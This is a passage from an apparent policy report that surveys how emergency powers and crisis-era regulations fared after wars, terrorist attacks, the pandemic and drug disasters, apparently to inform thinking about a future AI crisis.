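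Bryan Caplan, another economist, found this argument so convincing that he stopped believing Higgs's theory. But he then saw figures, which he discussed on Econlib (2014), showing that government's share of national product rose by about 25 percentage points in Sweden during the Second World War, compared with about 35 in the United States. Sweden had avoided the fighting, but staying neutral next to Nazi Germany was itself an expensive emergency.

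Cowen replied in the comments that the figures weakened Higgs's case more than they supported it, because Swedish spending later returned to its long-run trend. Caplan answered that the trend itself had become steeper in the 1930s and that only part of the wartime increase had disappeared. Higgs joined in to complain that the discussion had little to do with his argument.

Cowen is right that a spike in spending doesn't prove a ratchet if spending then falls back to trend. But the Swedish trend depends heavily on the starting year. If the Depression permanently raised the growth rate of government, a trend starting in the mid-1930s would hide the crisis's most important effect. If we start in the 1920s instead, we might attribute to the crisis spending on pensions and health care that a richer and older country would have chosen anyway. One country's figures aren't enough to tell which starting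 year is right.

### States of emergency around the world

Formal declarations of a state of emergency measure emergency power more directly than spending does. A declaration usually shifts power from the legislature and courts to the executive and lets the executive restrict civil rights. *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2024) reports that at least 137 countries had a state of emergency at some point between 1985 and 2014.

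States of emergency are also easy to abuse. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) examines 853 declarations and identifies 115 of them, about 13%, as unlawful. Autocratic governments broke their constitutions more often than democratic ones did. Unlawful declarations were also more common where the constitution required approval from a second legislative chamber, possibly because a government in a hurry is more likely to break the rules when there are more of them.

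Bjørnskov and Voigt have also built an index of how easily each constitution lets a government declare an emergency and what extra powers the government then gets. Researchers used it to compare natural disasters in up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011. For a given number of people affected, more people died where the constitution allowed the executive more emergency power. In those countries, serious disasters also brought more violations of basic rights, such as freedom from torture. But the results were much the same whether or not the government had declared an emergency. The differences may therefore reflect the kind of country that writes such a constitution more than the effects of the powers themselves.

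None of these figures measures how much power remained years later. Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney came closer in a study of 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016, which found that democracies were 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. The association is worrying, but a leader who already wants to weaken the courts has a motive to declare an emergency, and the unrest that leads to a declaration can itself damage a democracy. Many governments also declare emergencies after floods and earthquakes and later let them lapse without lasting harm.

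### Is there a mechanism?

The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule doubt that the ratchet exists. Civil libertarians often cite it to argue that judges should not defer to the executive in an emergency, because the executive will keep whatever power it gains. In *Accommodating Emergencies* (Posner and Vermeule, 2003), they object that nobody has identified a mechanism that lets power rise and then stops it from falling. It is not enough to say that people get used to emergency powers, because they could just as easily get used to living without them.

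Posner and Vermeule also think the theory makes voters and legislators implausibly short-sighted. If everyone knows emergency powers never go away, a sensible legislator should grant fewer of them or attach an end date. Like Cowen, they think technology and population growth explain the long rise of executive power better than repeated emergencies do. Some trends have gone the other way. American courts, for example, protect political dissent far more strongly today than they did during the First World War, when people went to prison for speaking against the draft.

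Higgs's iron triangles are one reason government power might rise more easily than it falls. Beneficiaries of an existing programme have the money, staff and inside knowledge to defend it, whereas people who would benefit from its repeal may not know that it affects them. This reason applies only to measures that create such beneficiaries.

The rules for making laws also help keep government power higher after a crisis. In the United States, a crisis can bring both houses of Congress and the president together behind a new power within weeks. To repeal it, opponents need majorities in both houses, usually including 60 of the 100 senators, and the signature of the president, who now holds the power. If the president vetoes the repeal, they need two-thirds of each house. A power can therefore survive for years after most legislators have turned against it. Any new law faces the same obstacles,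 but a crisis helps legislators overcome them when they create the power, and nothing comparable helps them when the danger ends. If the law has a sunset clause, however, the power expires unless its supporters can overcome those obstacles to renew it.

The argument about foresight is also weaker than it looks. A legislator may foresee that a power could last and still vote for it, because the attack is happening now and the harm from the power will come later, perhaps to an unpopular minority or to people too young to vote.

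Posner and Vermeule make a better point when they ask whether a lasting increase would be bad. Vermeule (2008) accepts that executives usually gain authority in emergencies, but asks whether they gain more than rational legislators would give them. If a disaster reveals a danger that will not go away, some of the new power ought to stay. In *Emergencies and Political Change*, a reply to the constitutional scholar Mark Tushnet, Posner and Vermeule agree that emergencies widen the range of what is politically possible, and add that this has often freed countries from a rigid and outdated status quo. Keeping much of the new power is therefore not in itself evidence of abuse, and keeping none of it would be a failure if the disaster had revealed a real weakness in every frontier AI model.

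### When rules shrink after a crisis

John Coffee, a corporate-law scholar, thinks serious financial reform can pass only after a crash, and he expects it to weaken afterwards. *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (Coffee 2012) calls this pattern the "Regulatory Sine Curve". Banks normally get their way because investors are numerous and badly organised. A crash makes the public angry enough for an ambitious politician to organise it, and a strict law passes. As attention fades, regulators water down the detailed rules, enforcement weakens, and eventually the legislature cuts back the law itself.

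Coffee's argument was partly a prediction, because he was writing less than two years after Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in response to the 2008 financial crisis. In *The retreat from systemic risk regulation*, Coffee (2018) checked how it had turned out. Regulators had drafted elaborate rules to limit bankers' incentive pay but never adopted them. They had also loosened the Volcker Rule, which restricts banks from trading for their own profit. Congress had raised the threshold at which a bank automatically faces the strictest supervision from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. Coffee thought the old threshold was probably too low and the new one possibly too high. Silicon Valley Bank, which fell between the two with about $209 billion in assets, collapsed in 2023. People still dispute whether stricter supervision would have saved it.

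The speed of the retreat varies widely. Parliament restricted the formation of companies after the South Sea Bubble, a stock-market crash in 1720, and the restrictions lasted more than a century. The American banking and securities laws of the 1930s survived largely untouched for about fifty years, but Dodd-Frank did so for at most a few. Coffee suggests that the earlier laws lasted longer because the crash of 1929 produced clearer villains, whereas few voters understand systemic risk, the danger that one bank's failure will bring down others. Looser rules also meant easier loans, which are popular with both parties.

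He found no comparable retreat in Europe. Power in the European Union is divided, which had slowed reform but also meant that no single party could win control and reverse it. This fits the argument about repeal, that laws tend to last longer when more people must agree to change them.

Coffee's evidence comes from a handful of financial crises. A rule that lasts fifty or a hundred years is also not short-lived. He also says that Dodd-Frank was crippled but not erased, and that the rules still in force in 2018 were better than what came before. By the formula above, some of the increase therefore remained even in his best example.

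Higgs and Coffee both draw on the theory, associated with the economist Mancur Olson, that small, well-organised groups usually defeat large, scattered ones when the public is not paying attention. They reach opposite conclusions because they look at different measures. After a crisis, an organised group defends measures that benefit it and works to remove those that restrict it for the benefit of everyone else. A power to monitor the public falls somewhere between, because it has an agency to defend it and often no organised industry against it.

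### Spending, agencies and legal powers

The evidence on spending supports only a narrow version of the ratchet effect. The largest wars, and perhaps the Depression, left some governments spending more for a long time. Smaller crises mostly did not, and even after a world war, the estimated share of the increase that lasted can be close to zero, depending on the trend and end date used. There is little reason to expect an AI disaster to raise public spending permanently unless the disaster is enormous.

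The evidence on agencies is more divided. The political scientist Herbert Kaufman found that of 175 US federal organisations that existed in 1923, 148 (85%) still existed in 1973. But David Lewis found that 62% of the agencies created after 1946 had gone by 1997. Neither study was limited to agencies created in a crisis. The War Industries Board, which directed much of the American economy in 1918, closed within weeks of the armistice, while other wartime bodies took on new work and continued. Emergency agencies therefore don't always last, but they have a better chance if they acquire clients, a permanent statute or a second purpose.

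The claim that government power stays higher after a crisis is best supported for legal powers, and only in a modest form. Some emergency powers stay in law after the danger has passed, because repeal takes deliberate effort and the people best placed to repeal them are often the ones who hold them. This does not mean that government power as a whole always rises, and it does not apply to powers that expire automatically or to rules that a strong industry wants to remove. The evidence comes mainly from the histories of particular laws, since nobody has counted how many emergency powers across many countries were still in force ten years later.

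## What became of emergency powers after wars, terrorist attacks and the pandemic?

Some emergency powers ended within months of the crisis that produced them, and others have lasted for decades. A single crisis often produced both kinds. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, for example, the US Congress put an end date on sixteen sections of a surveillance law. It later made fourteen of them permanent and let the other two lapse. Governments have also given up some very large powers, especially after wars, though histories of the ratchet effect tend to focus on the powers that lasted.

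### Wartime controls

The United States lifted most of its wartime price controls within fifteen months of victory. The Emergency Price Control Act of January 1942 let the Office of Price Administration cap rents and most prices. The agency also rationed sugar, meat and petrol. Petrol rationing ended the day after Japan's surrender, but price caps lasted longer because officials feared inflation. In June 1946 President Truman vetoed an extension he considered too weak, the caps lapsed, and consumer prices rose by almost 6% in July. Congress restored the caps that month, but farmers kept their cattle off the market and butchers ran out of meat. Truman lifted the meat caps in October. In November, four days after the Republicans won both houses of Congress, he ended nearly all the others.

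The price agency had tens of thousands of employees and thousands of local boards, so many people had a job or position to defend. It was still closed, because farmers, shopkeepers and many shoppers wanted the controls gone. Rent caps lasted longer because tenants benefited from them every month. New York State took over the federal rent controls in 1950, and rules descended from them still cover a small number of flats in New York.

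Britain rationed food from January 1940 until July 1954, and it rationed bread only after the war, from 1946 to 1948. Rationing continued after the war because food and foreign currency were still scarce, so this is not a case of an emergency measure outliving its emergency.

British identity cards fit the ratchet effect better. Parliament introduced them in 1939 for conscription, rationing and national security. Thirty-nine government agencies were using them by 1950, and the police routinely asked motorists to show them. In December 1950 one of them, Clarence Willcock, refused. The High Court upheld his conviction the following year, but the Lord Chief Justice criticised the police for using a wartime law for an unrelated purpose. The government abolished the cards in February 1952. The register behind them survived because the new National Health Service had adopted its numbers for patients.

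Legal states of emergency often outlasted the controls. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergency Powers* (2021), the American emergency of February 1917 ended in March 1921, more than two years after the armistice. Truman did not end the emergencies of 1939 and 1941 until April 1952, and Congress kept some powers in force until August 1953. He left in place the emergency he had declared in December 1950 over the Korean War, and his successors were still using it during the Vietnam War.

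Congress again gave the president power over wages and prices in 1970. That statute expired automatically in 1974, but controls on oil prices continued under a separate law until 1981.

### The American law against permanent emergencies

In 1972 Senators Frank Church and Charles Mathias set out to study how Congress might end the Korean War emergency, declared in 1950. Their committee found that the United States was under four states of emergency. Franklin Roosevelt had declared one over the banking crisis in March 1933, and few members of Congress seem to have known that it was still in effect. President Nixon had declared the other two, over a postal strike in 1970 and the balance of payments in 1971. No procedure existed for ending any of the four automatically. The committee also counted 470 provisions of federal law that gave the executive extraordinary powers in an emergency.

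The National Emergencies Act of 1976 was meant to prevent this from happening again. Under the act, the standby powers that the four old declarations had activated went dormant after two years. Any new emergency would end after one year unless the president announced that it would continue, and Congress could end it sooner by a majority vote in each house. The House passed its version of the bill by 388 votes to 5.

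The new rules soon lost much of their force. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled, in an immigration case, that Congress could not overturn executive decisions by a vote that bypassed the president. Congress amended the Act in 1985, and ending an emergency has since required either the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house. The Act also required both houses to consider a vote on every emergency every six months, but they ignored that duty for more than forty years.

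The longest-running emergency under the Act began on 14 November 1979, ten days after Iranian students took American diplomats hostage in Tehran. President Carter used it to freeze the Iranian government's property. Iran released the hostages in January 1981, but every president since Carter has renewed the emergency. The latest notice, the White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran* (2026), extends it beyond its 47th anniversary on the grounds that relations with Iran have not returned to normal and the two countries are still carrying out the agreements of January 1981.

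This emergency, like most under the 1976 Act, is the legal basis for economic sanctions, and it does not resemble martial law. If the president let it expire, the freeze would lose its legal basis. Congress could have written a permanent sanctions law instead, but renewing the emergency each year is easier and requires much less of Congress.

Presidents have also declared emergencies to keep ordinary rules in force. When the statute behind American export controls lapsed, as it did several times from 1983 onwards, the president declared an emergency and used it to continue the regulations. George W. Bush did this in August 2001. In 2018 Congress passed a permanent replacement, the law officials used against Anthropic in June 2026, but the president renewed Bush's emergency again in August 2025. The export statute's end date therefore had little effect, because the president could keep much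 the same rules in force under another statute.

### How many American emergencies end?

The number of US national emergencies keeps growing. Aftergood (2019), in *National Emergencies, and More from CRS*, reported 30 in effect and 21 that had ended. By November 2021 the Congressional Research Service counted 37 in effect and 25 that had ended, although it could not establish the status of three of those 25. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) put the number of declarations at 91 in February 2026, with more than half still in effect. President Trump contributed to the jump by declaring about seven in the first month of his second term, which The Spokesman-Review reported was the average for a full four-year term between 1981 and 2025.

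These totals make persistence look more common than it is, because many of the emergencies are recent. Older ones are a fairer test. The Brennan Center, a legal research institute at New York University, lists the status of each declaration as of June 2026 in *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*. Of the first 33, declared between November 1979 and 14 September 2001, 23 had ended and nine were still in effect. The status of the remaining one is unclear, because no president seems ever to have ended or renewed it.

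Several emergencies ended when their cause did. President George H. W. Bush revoked the emergency over Nicaragua in March 1990, after the Sandinista government lost an election, and the one over South Africa in July 1991, as apartheid was being dismantled. But in at least five of the 23 cases, a new emergency covered the same subject. For example, an emergency over Russian uranium expired in June 2013, a year after President Obama declared another that protected the same property.

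The yearly renewal deadline has sometimes been a formality. In early 2018 the White House missed the deadline for a second Iran emergency, possibly by oversight, and the emergency technically lapsed for two months before the president continued it.

Congress has ended only one emergency, the one for COVID-19, according to POGO, a government watchdog group. President Biden agreed to end it in April 2023, a month earlier than he had planned. In 2019 both houses voted twice to end Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, but Trump vetoed both resolutions. Biden ended that emergency on his first day in office.

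House leaders have since made such votes harder to hold. The 1976 Act gives committees a set number of days to release a resolution for a vote. According to the National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes, the House adopted rules under which long stretches of 2025 did not count toward that limit. The House eventually passed a resolution, *H. J. Res. 72* (2026), to end the emergency Trump had used to put tariffs on Canada. Nine days later the Supreme Court held that the emergency statute Trump had relied on did not authorise any tariffs.

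### Britain's temporary terrorism act

On 21 November 1974, bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people. Eight days later the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act became law. Civil servants had already prepared a draft, and Parliament debated it through the night and passed it without a formal vote. Roy Jenkins, the home secretary, called the Act's powers "unprecedented in peacetime". Ministers could ban the Irish Republican Army (IRA) and expel people from Great Britain to Northern Ireland without a trial. Police could hold a suspect for 48 hours, or for up to seven days with the home secretary's permission.

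The Act was due to expire after six months, but Parliament renewed it, replaced it with similar acts in 1976, 1984 and 1989, and kept renewing those. Jenkins wrote in his memoirs that he did not regret introducing it, but would have been horrified to learn that it would still be law nearly two decades later.

Police used the detention power widely. In *Suspect Community* (1993), the sociologist Paddy Hillyard reported that police had held about 7,000 people in Great Britain under the acts by the end of 1991 and released more than four in five without charge. In 1988 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain had held four men too long without bringing them before a judge. The government kept the power and formally suspended the relevant part of its human-rights obligations.

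IRA violence continued for most of this period, so the renewals responded to a real danger. The years after the violence subsided are a clearer test of whether the powers would outlast that danger. After the 1998 peace agreement, the government replaced the temporary laws with the Terrorism Act 2000, which took effect in February 2001 and has no end date. The new law covered terrorism of every kind, including political and religious violence unrelated to Ireland. But it softened one of the harshest earlier powers and removed another. A judge now had to approve detention beyond 48 hours, and the government could no longer expel people to Northern Ireland.

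An earlier British law of the same type did end. In 1939 Parliament passed an act against a previous IRA bombing campaign, with a limit of two years. The campaign soon faded. Parliament extended the act but let it lapse in the early 1950s.

### France after the Paris attacks

Gunmen and suicide bombers killed 130 people in and around Paris on 13 November 2015. President François Hollande declared a state of emergency that night under a law written in 1955 for the war in Algeria. The law requires Parliament to approve any state of emergency lasting more than twelve days. The National Assembly voted 551 to 6 to extend it for three months and expand the government's powers. Officials could order house arrests and searches without first asking a judge.

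Parliament extended the emergency six times in all. Hollande announced on 14 July 2016 that it would end later that month. That evening a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people, and Parliament extended the emergency for another six months.

The government also used these powers against people with no connection to terrorism. During the United Nations climate conference in Paris in late 2015, it put two dozen environmental activists under house arrest. By May 2017, Amnesty International had counted 155 orders banning protests and 639 barring named individuals from attending them. Most of the 639 concerned demonstrations against a labour law.

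The emergency ended on 1 November 2017, almost two years after it began. Two days earlier, President Emmanuel Macron had signed a law that put milder versions of its main powers into ordinary legislation:

- Officials can still confine a suspect, but to an area no smaller than a town, and for a maximum of twelve months.
- Police can still search a home to prevent terrorism, but a judge has to approve the search first.
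- Officials can close places of worship that incite terrorism, and set up security zones around events.

Parliament set several of these powers to expire in December 2020, extended them to July 2021, and then made them permanent. The French state therefore has more power than before the attacks, though less than during the emergency. The 1955 law also remains available, and the government used it again for two weeks in May 2024, during riots in the Pacific territory of New Caledonia.

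### The PATRIOT Act

President George W. Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act on 26 October 2001, 45 days after the attacks on New York and Washington. Congress set sixteen of its surveillance sections to expire at the end of 2005. The expiring sections listed in the Congressional Research Service's *USA PATRIOT Act Sunset* include search warrants valid nationwide, warrants for stored voicemail, and easier access to records of whom a person calls.

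As the expiry date for sixteen sections of the USA PATRIOT Act approached, Congress postponed it by a few weeks. It then made fourteen of them permanent in a law that Bush signed on 9 March 2006, as the Congressional Research Service's *USA PATRIOT Improvement and Reauthorization Act of 2005* explains. Those fourteen still have no end date. Some were useful in ordinary criminal cases and had attracted little opposition.

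The other two sections were more controversial. Section 206 allowed "roving" wiretaps, which follow a suspect from one phone to another. Section 215 let the FBI obtain "any tangible thing", such as business or library records, if it was relevant to an investigation of terrorism or espionage. A third power, from 2004 and with the same end date, allowed surveillance of a foreign "lone wolf" suspected of terrorism, even without evidence linking the suspect to any group or government.

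*Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions* (Liu, 2021) describes how Congress repeatedly extended the provisions' end date, once for only three months. Congress renewed the lone-wolf power even though the Justice Department had admitted in 2009 that it had never used it.

Secrecy made the early renewals less meaningful than they looked. From 2006 the government used Section 215 to collect the phone records of millions of Americans in bulk. Most of the public and many legislators did not know this until Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, leaked the evidence in 2013. Congress missed the next renewal deadline, on 1 June 2015, and the three powers lapsed for a day. On 2 June it restored them in the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended bulk collection by requiring each request to name a specific person, account, device or similar identifier.

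The narrower programme did not last long either. In 2018 the National Security Agency said that phone companies had sent it records it had no right to receive, and it deleted three years' worth of data. By 2019 it was considering closing the programme. The three powers expired on 15 March 2020. Both houses of Congress passed bills that spring to renew them with further limits, but never agreed on a common text.

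The relevant law went back to its wording of 25 October 2001, the day before Bush signed the Act. A large exception keeps the expired powers available for investigations that began before the deadline and for offences committed before it. Investigators who opened an inquiry into a terrorist network in 2019 could therefore keep using Section 215 for years.

### Section 702 in 2026

The largest surviving surveillance power from the same period lapsed in June 2026, but the surveillance has not yet stopped. After the 2001 attacks, Bush secretly authorised the National Security Agency to intercept some international communications without warrants. Newspapers exposed the programme in 2005. Congress then gave this kind of surveillance a legal basis, first through a temporary law in 2007 and then through Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which it added in 2008.

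Section 702 allowed agencies to target foreigners outside the United States without a court order for each one. Once a year, a special court reviewed the general procedures, and American companies then had to hand over the targets' messages. If an American wrote to a target, the agencies collected that message too, and the FBI could later search for it without a warrant. For years, critics in both parties have wanted to require a warrant for such searches.

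Congress renewed Section 702 in 2012, 2018 and 2024. The next deadline was in April 2026, and House Republican leaders tried to renew it for five years, then for 18 months. Both attempts failed, so Congress extended it to 30 April, Michigan Public (2026) reported. Hours before that deadline, Congress added another 45 days in a bill that passed the House 261 to 111. Then Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official and political ally, as acting head of the intelligence agencies, and Democrats who had been willing to support a renewal backed out, according to CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026). On 12 June, the day the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic, Congress missed a renewal deadline for this power for the first time in nearly two decades, according to States Newsroom's *A US spying law expires amid distrust of Trump moves* (2026).

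The automatic repeal of Section 702 had little immediate effect because, by law, court approvals already in force continue until they expire, and the court had reportedly given its yearly approval in March. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that companies must still comply until then and that the court can punish them if they refuse. Once the approval expires, the government will generally need a separate order, supported by evidence, for each target. Before the lapse, two senior Republican senators urged the administration to find other ways of collecting the information and, if necessary, to draft an executive order to fill the gap.

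*Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reported on 20 November that Congress had still not restored Section 702, but that collection can continue until 17 March 2027. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a plan to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill before the new Congress meets in January. Jim Himes, who is in line to chair the House intelligence committee, supports a quick renewal because he expects the next Congress to pass "a very different 702".

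It is too early to count Section 702 as ended. Members of both parties want some version of it back, and the main argument is about warrants. But the deadline has given reformers leverage they would have lacked if Congress had made the section permanent in 2008.

### Britain's Coronavirus Act

The British government introduced its Coronavirus Bill on 19 March 2020, and it became law six days later. Among other things, the Act let police detain people who might be infectious, postponed elections and allowed courts to hear cases by video. Most of it was due to expire after two years. The House of Commons also had to vote every six months on whether to keep the temporary parts, and ministers could end individual sections early.

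The Commons approved the Act by wide margins, 330 votes to 24 in September 2020 and 484 to 76 in March 2021, but ministers dropped some powers along the way, including some they had never used. Prosecutors reviewed the charges that police had brought under the detention power during the first year and found that all of them were wrong. Nearly all the remaining temporary sections expired on schedule in March 2022. Ministers kept a few rules about courts for some months longer, while Parliament put remote hearings into permanent law.

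The Coronavirus Act 2020 is one of the clearest examples of an emergency law that ended on time, but England's lockdowns did not depend on it. Ministers ordered people to stay at home under the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984, which Parliament had strengthened in 2008. They issued new restrictions through regulations, often before Parliament had voted on them. Those regulations are no longer in force, but the 1984 Act still is and would allow another lockdown.

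The Coronavirus Act's expiry did not affect England's lockdown powers, which came from a separate law. Scotland had no equivalent law, so its ministers used powers in the Act itself. Because those powers were about to expire, the Scottish government asked for permanent ones, and the Scottish Parliament granted them in June 2022, with added safeguards.

### Restrictions on movement

In the spring of 2020, governments confined billions of people to their homes. Almost none of those orders remain. Researchers at Oxford University scored restrictions daily in more than 180 countries until the end of 2022 and recorded a steep fall as vaccines spread and milder variants took over. England abolished the legal duty to isolate after a positive test in February 2022, the same month Australia reopened its border to vaccinated tourists. Among the large countries, China kept its restrictions longest.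 It abandoned mass lockdowns in December 2022, after street protests and when infections were already rising fast.

Restrictions that fell mainly on outsiders lasted longer than lockdowns, which were expensive and hard on nearly everyone. In March 2020 the United States began using a public-health law, known as Title 42, to expel migrants at its borders without hearing their asylum claims. The expulsions continued until May 2023, long after American restaurants and stadiums had reopened, and border officers carried out about 2.8 million of them. Officials of both parties had come to rely on the law to manage the border, a purpose that had little to do with disease.

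Governments also put pandemic tracking tools to other uses. Singapore's government had promised that data from its contact-tracing app would serve only to trace infections, then admitted in January 2021 that the police could obtain it for criminal investigations. After an outcry, Parliament restricted police access to serious crimes such as murder. In the Chinese city of Zhengzhou in 2022, officials turned the health codes of more than a thousand bank customers red, which stopped many of them from travelling to protest about their frozen savings. The authorities later punished five officials.

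### What V-Dem measured

The widest survey of how governments abused their pandemic powers comes from the V-Dem Institute, a research centre at the University of Gothenburg that measures democracy around the world. Its researchers followed 144 countries from March 2020 to June 2021. They did not treat a lockdown as a violation in itself, since international law allows governments to restrict many rights in an emergency. They looked for seven kinds of abuse:

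- measures that discriminated against a minority;
- limits on rights that no emergency can suspend, such as freedom from torture;
- violent or otherwise abusive enforcement;
- emergency measures with no time limit;
- restrictions on the legislature that went too far or lasted too long;
- official disinformation about the virus;
- restrictions on the media.

The researchers graded the severity of each violation, using laws, official statements and reports by journalists and human-rights groups, and combined the grades into an index for each country. V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2021* found that in the first year, nine democracies committed major violations and 23 committed moderate ones, while 55 autocracies committed major or moderate violations. These 87 countries were about 60% of those in the study. Restrictions on the media were the most common violation and occurred in about two-thirds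 of countries. About a third of countries adopted emergency measures without a time limit.

In *Pandemic Backsliding* (2021), Amanda Edgell and colleagues, who built the dataset, found no sign that countries with more violations had lower death rates. Death counts from autocracies are unreliable, so the finding is weak evidence about what the measures achieved, but it does suggest that governments could have fought the virus without most of the abuses.

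There is less evidence about how long the measures lasted. V-Dem found that the pandemic had only a limited direct effect on its main index of liberal democracy in 2020, but warned that the longer-term effects might be worse. Its later reports show democracy declining in many countries, but the decline began well before the pandemic. The detailed data stop in June 2021, when many countries were still fighting large outbreaks, so they cannot show how many violations outlasted the emergency. Whether a measure had a time limit also doesn't establish how long it lasted, because governments may have renewed limited measures many times and ended others quickly.

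Hungary shows how counting only pandemic emergencies can miss emergency rule that continues on other grounds. On 30 March 2020, its parliament let Prime Minister Viktor Orbán's government rule by decree with no end date, which critics called the end of Hungarian democracy. The March law also permanently widened the crime of spreading false information during an emergency. The government gave up the power to rule by decree in June, but at the same time parliament made it easier to declare a health emergency in future. Hungary declared a second pandemic emergency in November 2020, which lasted until the end of May 2022. Days before it ended, parliament amended the constitution to allow an emergency because of a war in a neighbouring country, and Orbán declared one over Ukraine. His government was still renewing it in 2025.

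### How the powers ended

The table sets the formal time limit of each power beside what happened to it.

| Power | Formal time limit | Years in force | How it ended | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US wartime price controls | Fixed date, extended several times | 1942–46 (almost 5) | President lifted most of them | Rent controls, some of which New York took over |
| British identity cards | Until the government declared the emergency over | 1939–52 (12) | Government abolished them | Numbers used by the health service |
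| British food rationing | Periodic renewal of the underlying powers | 1940–54 (14) | Government ended it as supplies recovered | Little |
| US Korean War emergency | None | 1950–78 (almost 28) | National Emergencies Act made its powers dormant | Standby powers that a new declaration could activate |
| US emergency over Iran | One year, renewable by the president | 1979 to the present (47) | Still in force | The whole emergency |
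| UK Prevention of Terrorism Acts | Six months at first, later a year, renewable by Parliament | 1974–2001 (26) | Permanent law replaced them | Bans on organisations and long detention, now with a judge's approval |
| French state of emergency | Twelve days, then periods set by Parliament | 2015–17 (almost 2) | Expired after six extensions | Milder versions of its main powers, permanent since 2021 |
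| PATRIOT Act, fourteen sections | End of 2005, briefly extended | 2001 to the present (25) | Congress made them permanent in 2006 | All fourteen |
| PATRIOT Act, Sections 206 and 215 | End of 2005, extended repeatedly | 2001–20 (18) | Narrowed in 2015, expired in 2020 | Use in older investigations |
| Section 702 surveillance | Several years at a time | 2008–26 (almost 18) | Expired in June 2026 | Collection until March 2027, with a renewal under discussion |
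| UK Coronavirus Act | Two years, with a vote every six months | 2020–22 (2) | Nearly all temporary parts expired on time | Remote court hearings; new permanent powers in Scotland |
| English lockdown rules | Short periods set in each regulation | 2020–22 (almost 2) | Ministers revoked them or let them expire | The 1984 Act that authorised them |
| US border expulsions under Title 42 | None fixed | 2020–23 (3) | Ended with the public-health emergency | The public-health law behind them |

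## What became of restrictions on technologies after accidents and scares?

Unlike police powers, which fall on citizens who seldom organise to remove them, restrictions on a technology fall on an industry with lawyers and customers. Coffee's account of financial reform would therefore predict that these restrictions shrink as public attention fades. Some did; the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, was carrying passengers again within two years of its grounding. But American drug companies still have to meet requirements that Congress wrote in 1938 and 1962, and Germany has no working nuclear power stations.

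### Medicines

In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze. The company did not test the mixture for toxicity, because no law required it to. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) assigned almost all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to find the remaining bottles and recovered about 234 of the 240 gallons. Its legal grounds for seizing them were weak, resting on the fact that the product was labeled an "elixir", which was supposed to contain alcohol, and had none.

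A bill to replace the drug law of 1906 had by then spent years in Congress. According to Ballentine (1981), in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, legislators had settled most of their disagreements by 1937 but had stopped making progress. An FDA history says the public outcry pushed the bill through and also reshaped its section on drugs. From June 1938, a company had to submit evidence that a new drug was safe, and could sell it after 60 days if the FDA did not object. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* describes how this change turned the FDA from an agency that mostly confiscated bad products into one that evaluated new ones.

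The 1938 law worked as intended against thalidomide, a sedative that a West German company began selling in 1957. The drug caused severe malformations in roughly 10,000 babies worldwide. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, refused to clear it for sale because she found the safety evidence inadequate. Few American babies were affected, and most of their mothers had taken samples that the company that hoped to sell it in the United States had given to doctors as an experimental drug.

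Congress nevertheless responded with a much stronger law. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on drug prices and ineffective medicines since 1959, and his bill was in trouble until newspapers told Kelsey's story in July 1962. Congress passed it unanimously that October. The FDA now had to approve each drug before sale, and companies had to prove in controlled trials that it worked. The requirement to prove effectiveness had little to do with thalidomide, which was quite effective as a sedative. Other parts of the law addressed the disaster more directly, such as tighter control of experimental drugs and a duty to obtain patients' consent.

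In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated the cost of the 1962 amendments. American companies had introduced about 42 drugs a year with a new active ingredient between 1951 and 1962, but only about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Based on the earlier relationship between market size and the number of new drugs, Peltzman calculated that the old rate would have continued without the law. He valued the missing drugs by what patients had been willing to pay for earlier ones. After subtracting the money people saved by buying fewer useless drugs, he concluded that the amendments had cost patients as much as a 5 to 10% tax on prescription medicines.

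McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) challenged the calculation in the journal that had published it, and the argument has continued since. One weakness is that sales reflect what doctors and patients believed about a drug, and Congress had acted because those beliefs were often wrong. When the FDA reviewed 3,443 products it had cleared before 1962, it found 1,051 ineffective. Other things also changed besides regulation. Drug companies' research became less productive in Britain too, which had no such efficacy requirement in the 1960s, though the decline was steeper in the United States. The amendments probably did delay or prevent some useful drugs, but Peltzman's figure is too uncertain to show that patients lost overall.

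For two decades the people harmed by slow approvals were hard to identify, since few patients know that a drug they need would exist under a different law. AIDS made them visible. In October 1988 hundreds of protesters, many of them ill, surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental treatments. In 1992 the agency began approving some drugs for serious diseases on early evidence, such as a laboratory measurement, if the company promised to confirm the benefit later. Congress also let the agency charge companies fees and hire more reviewers. *Peltzman Revisited* finds that easier rules for generic drugs, especially from 2017, lowered prices enough to outweigh the loss of some innovation. It also finds that the accelerated approval of COVID-19 vaccines in 2020 had very large net benefits.

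US law still requires drugs to be safe and effective. In 1998 the FDA approved thalidomide itself for a complication of leprosy, but required contraception and pregnancy tests for women who could become pregnant.

### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

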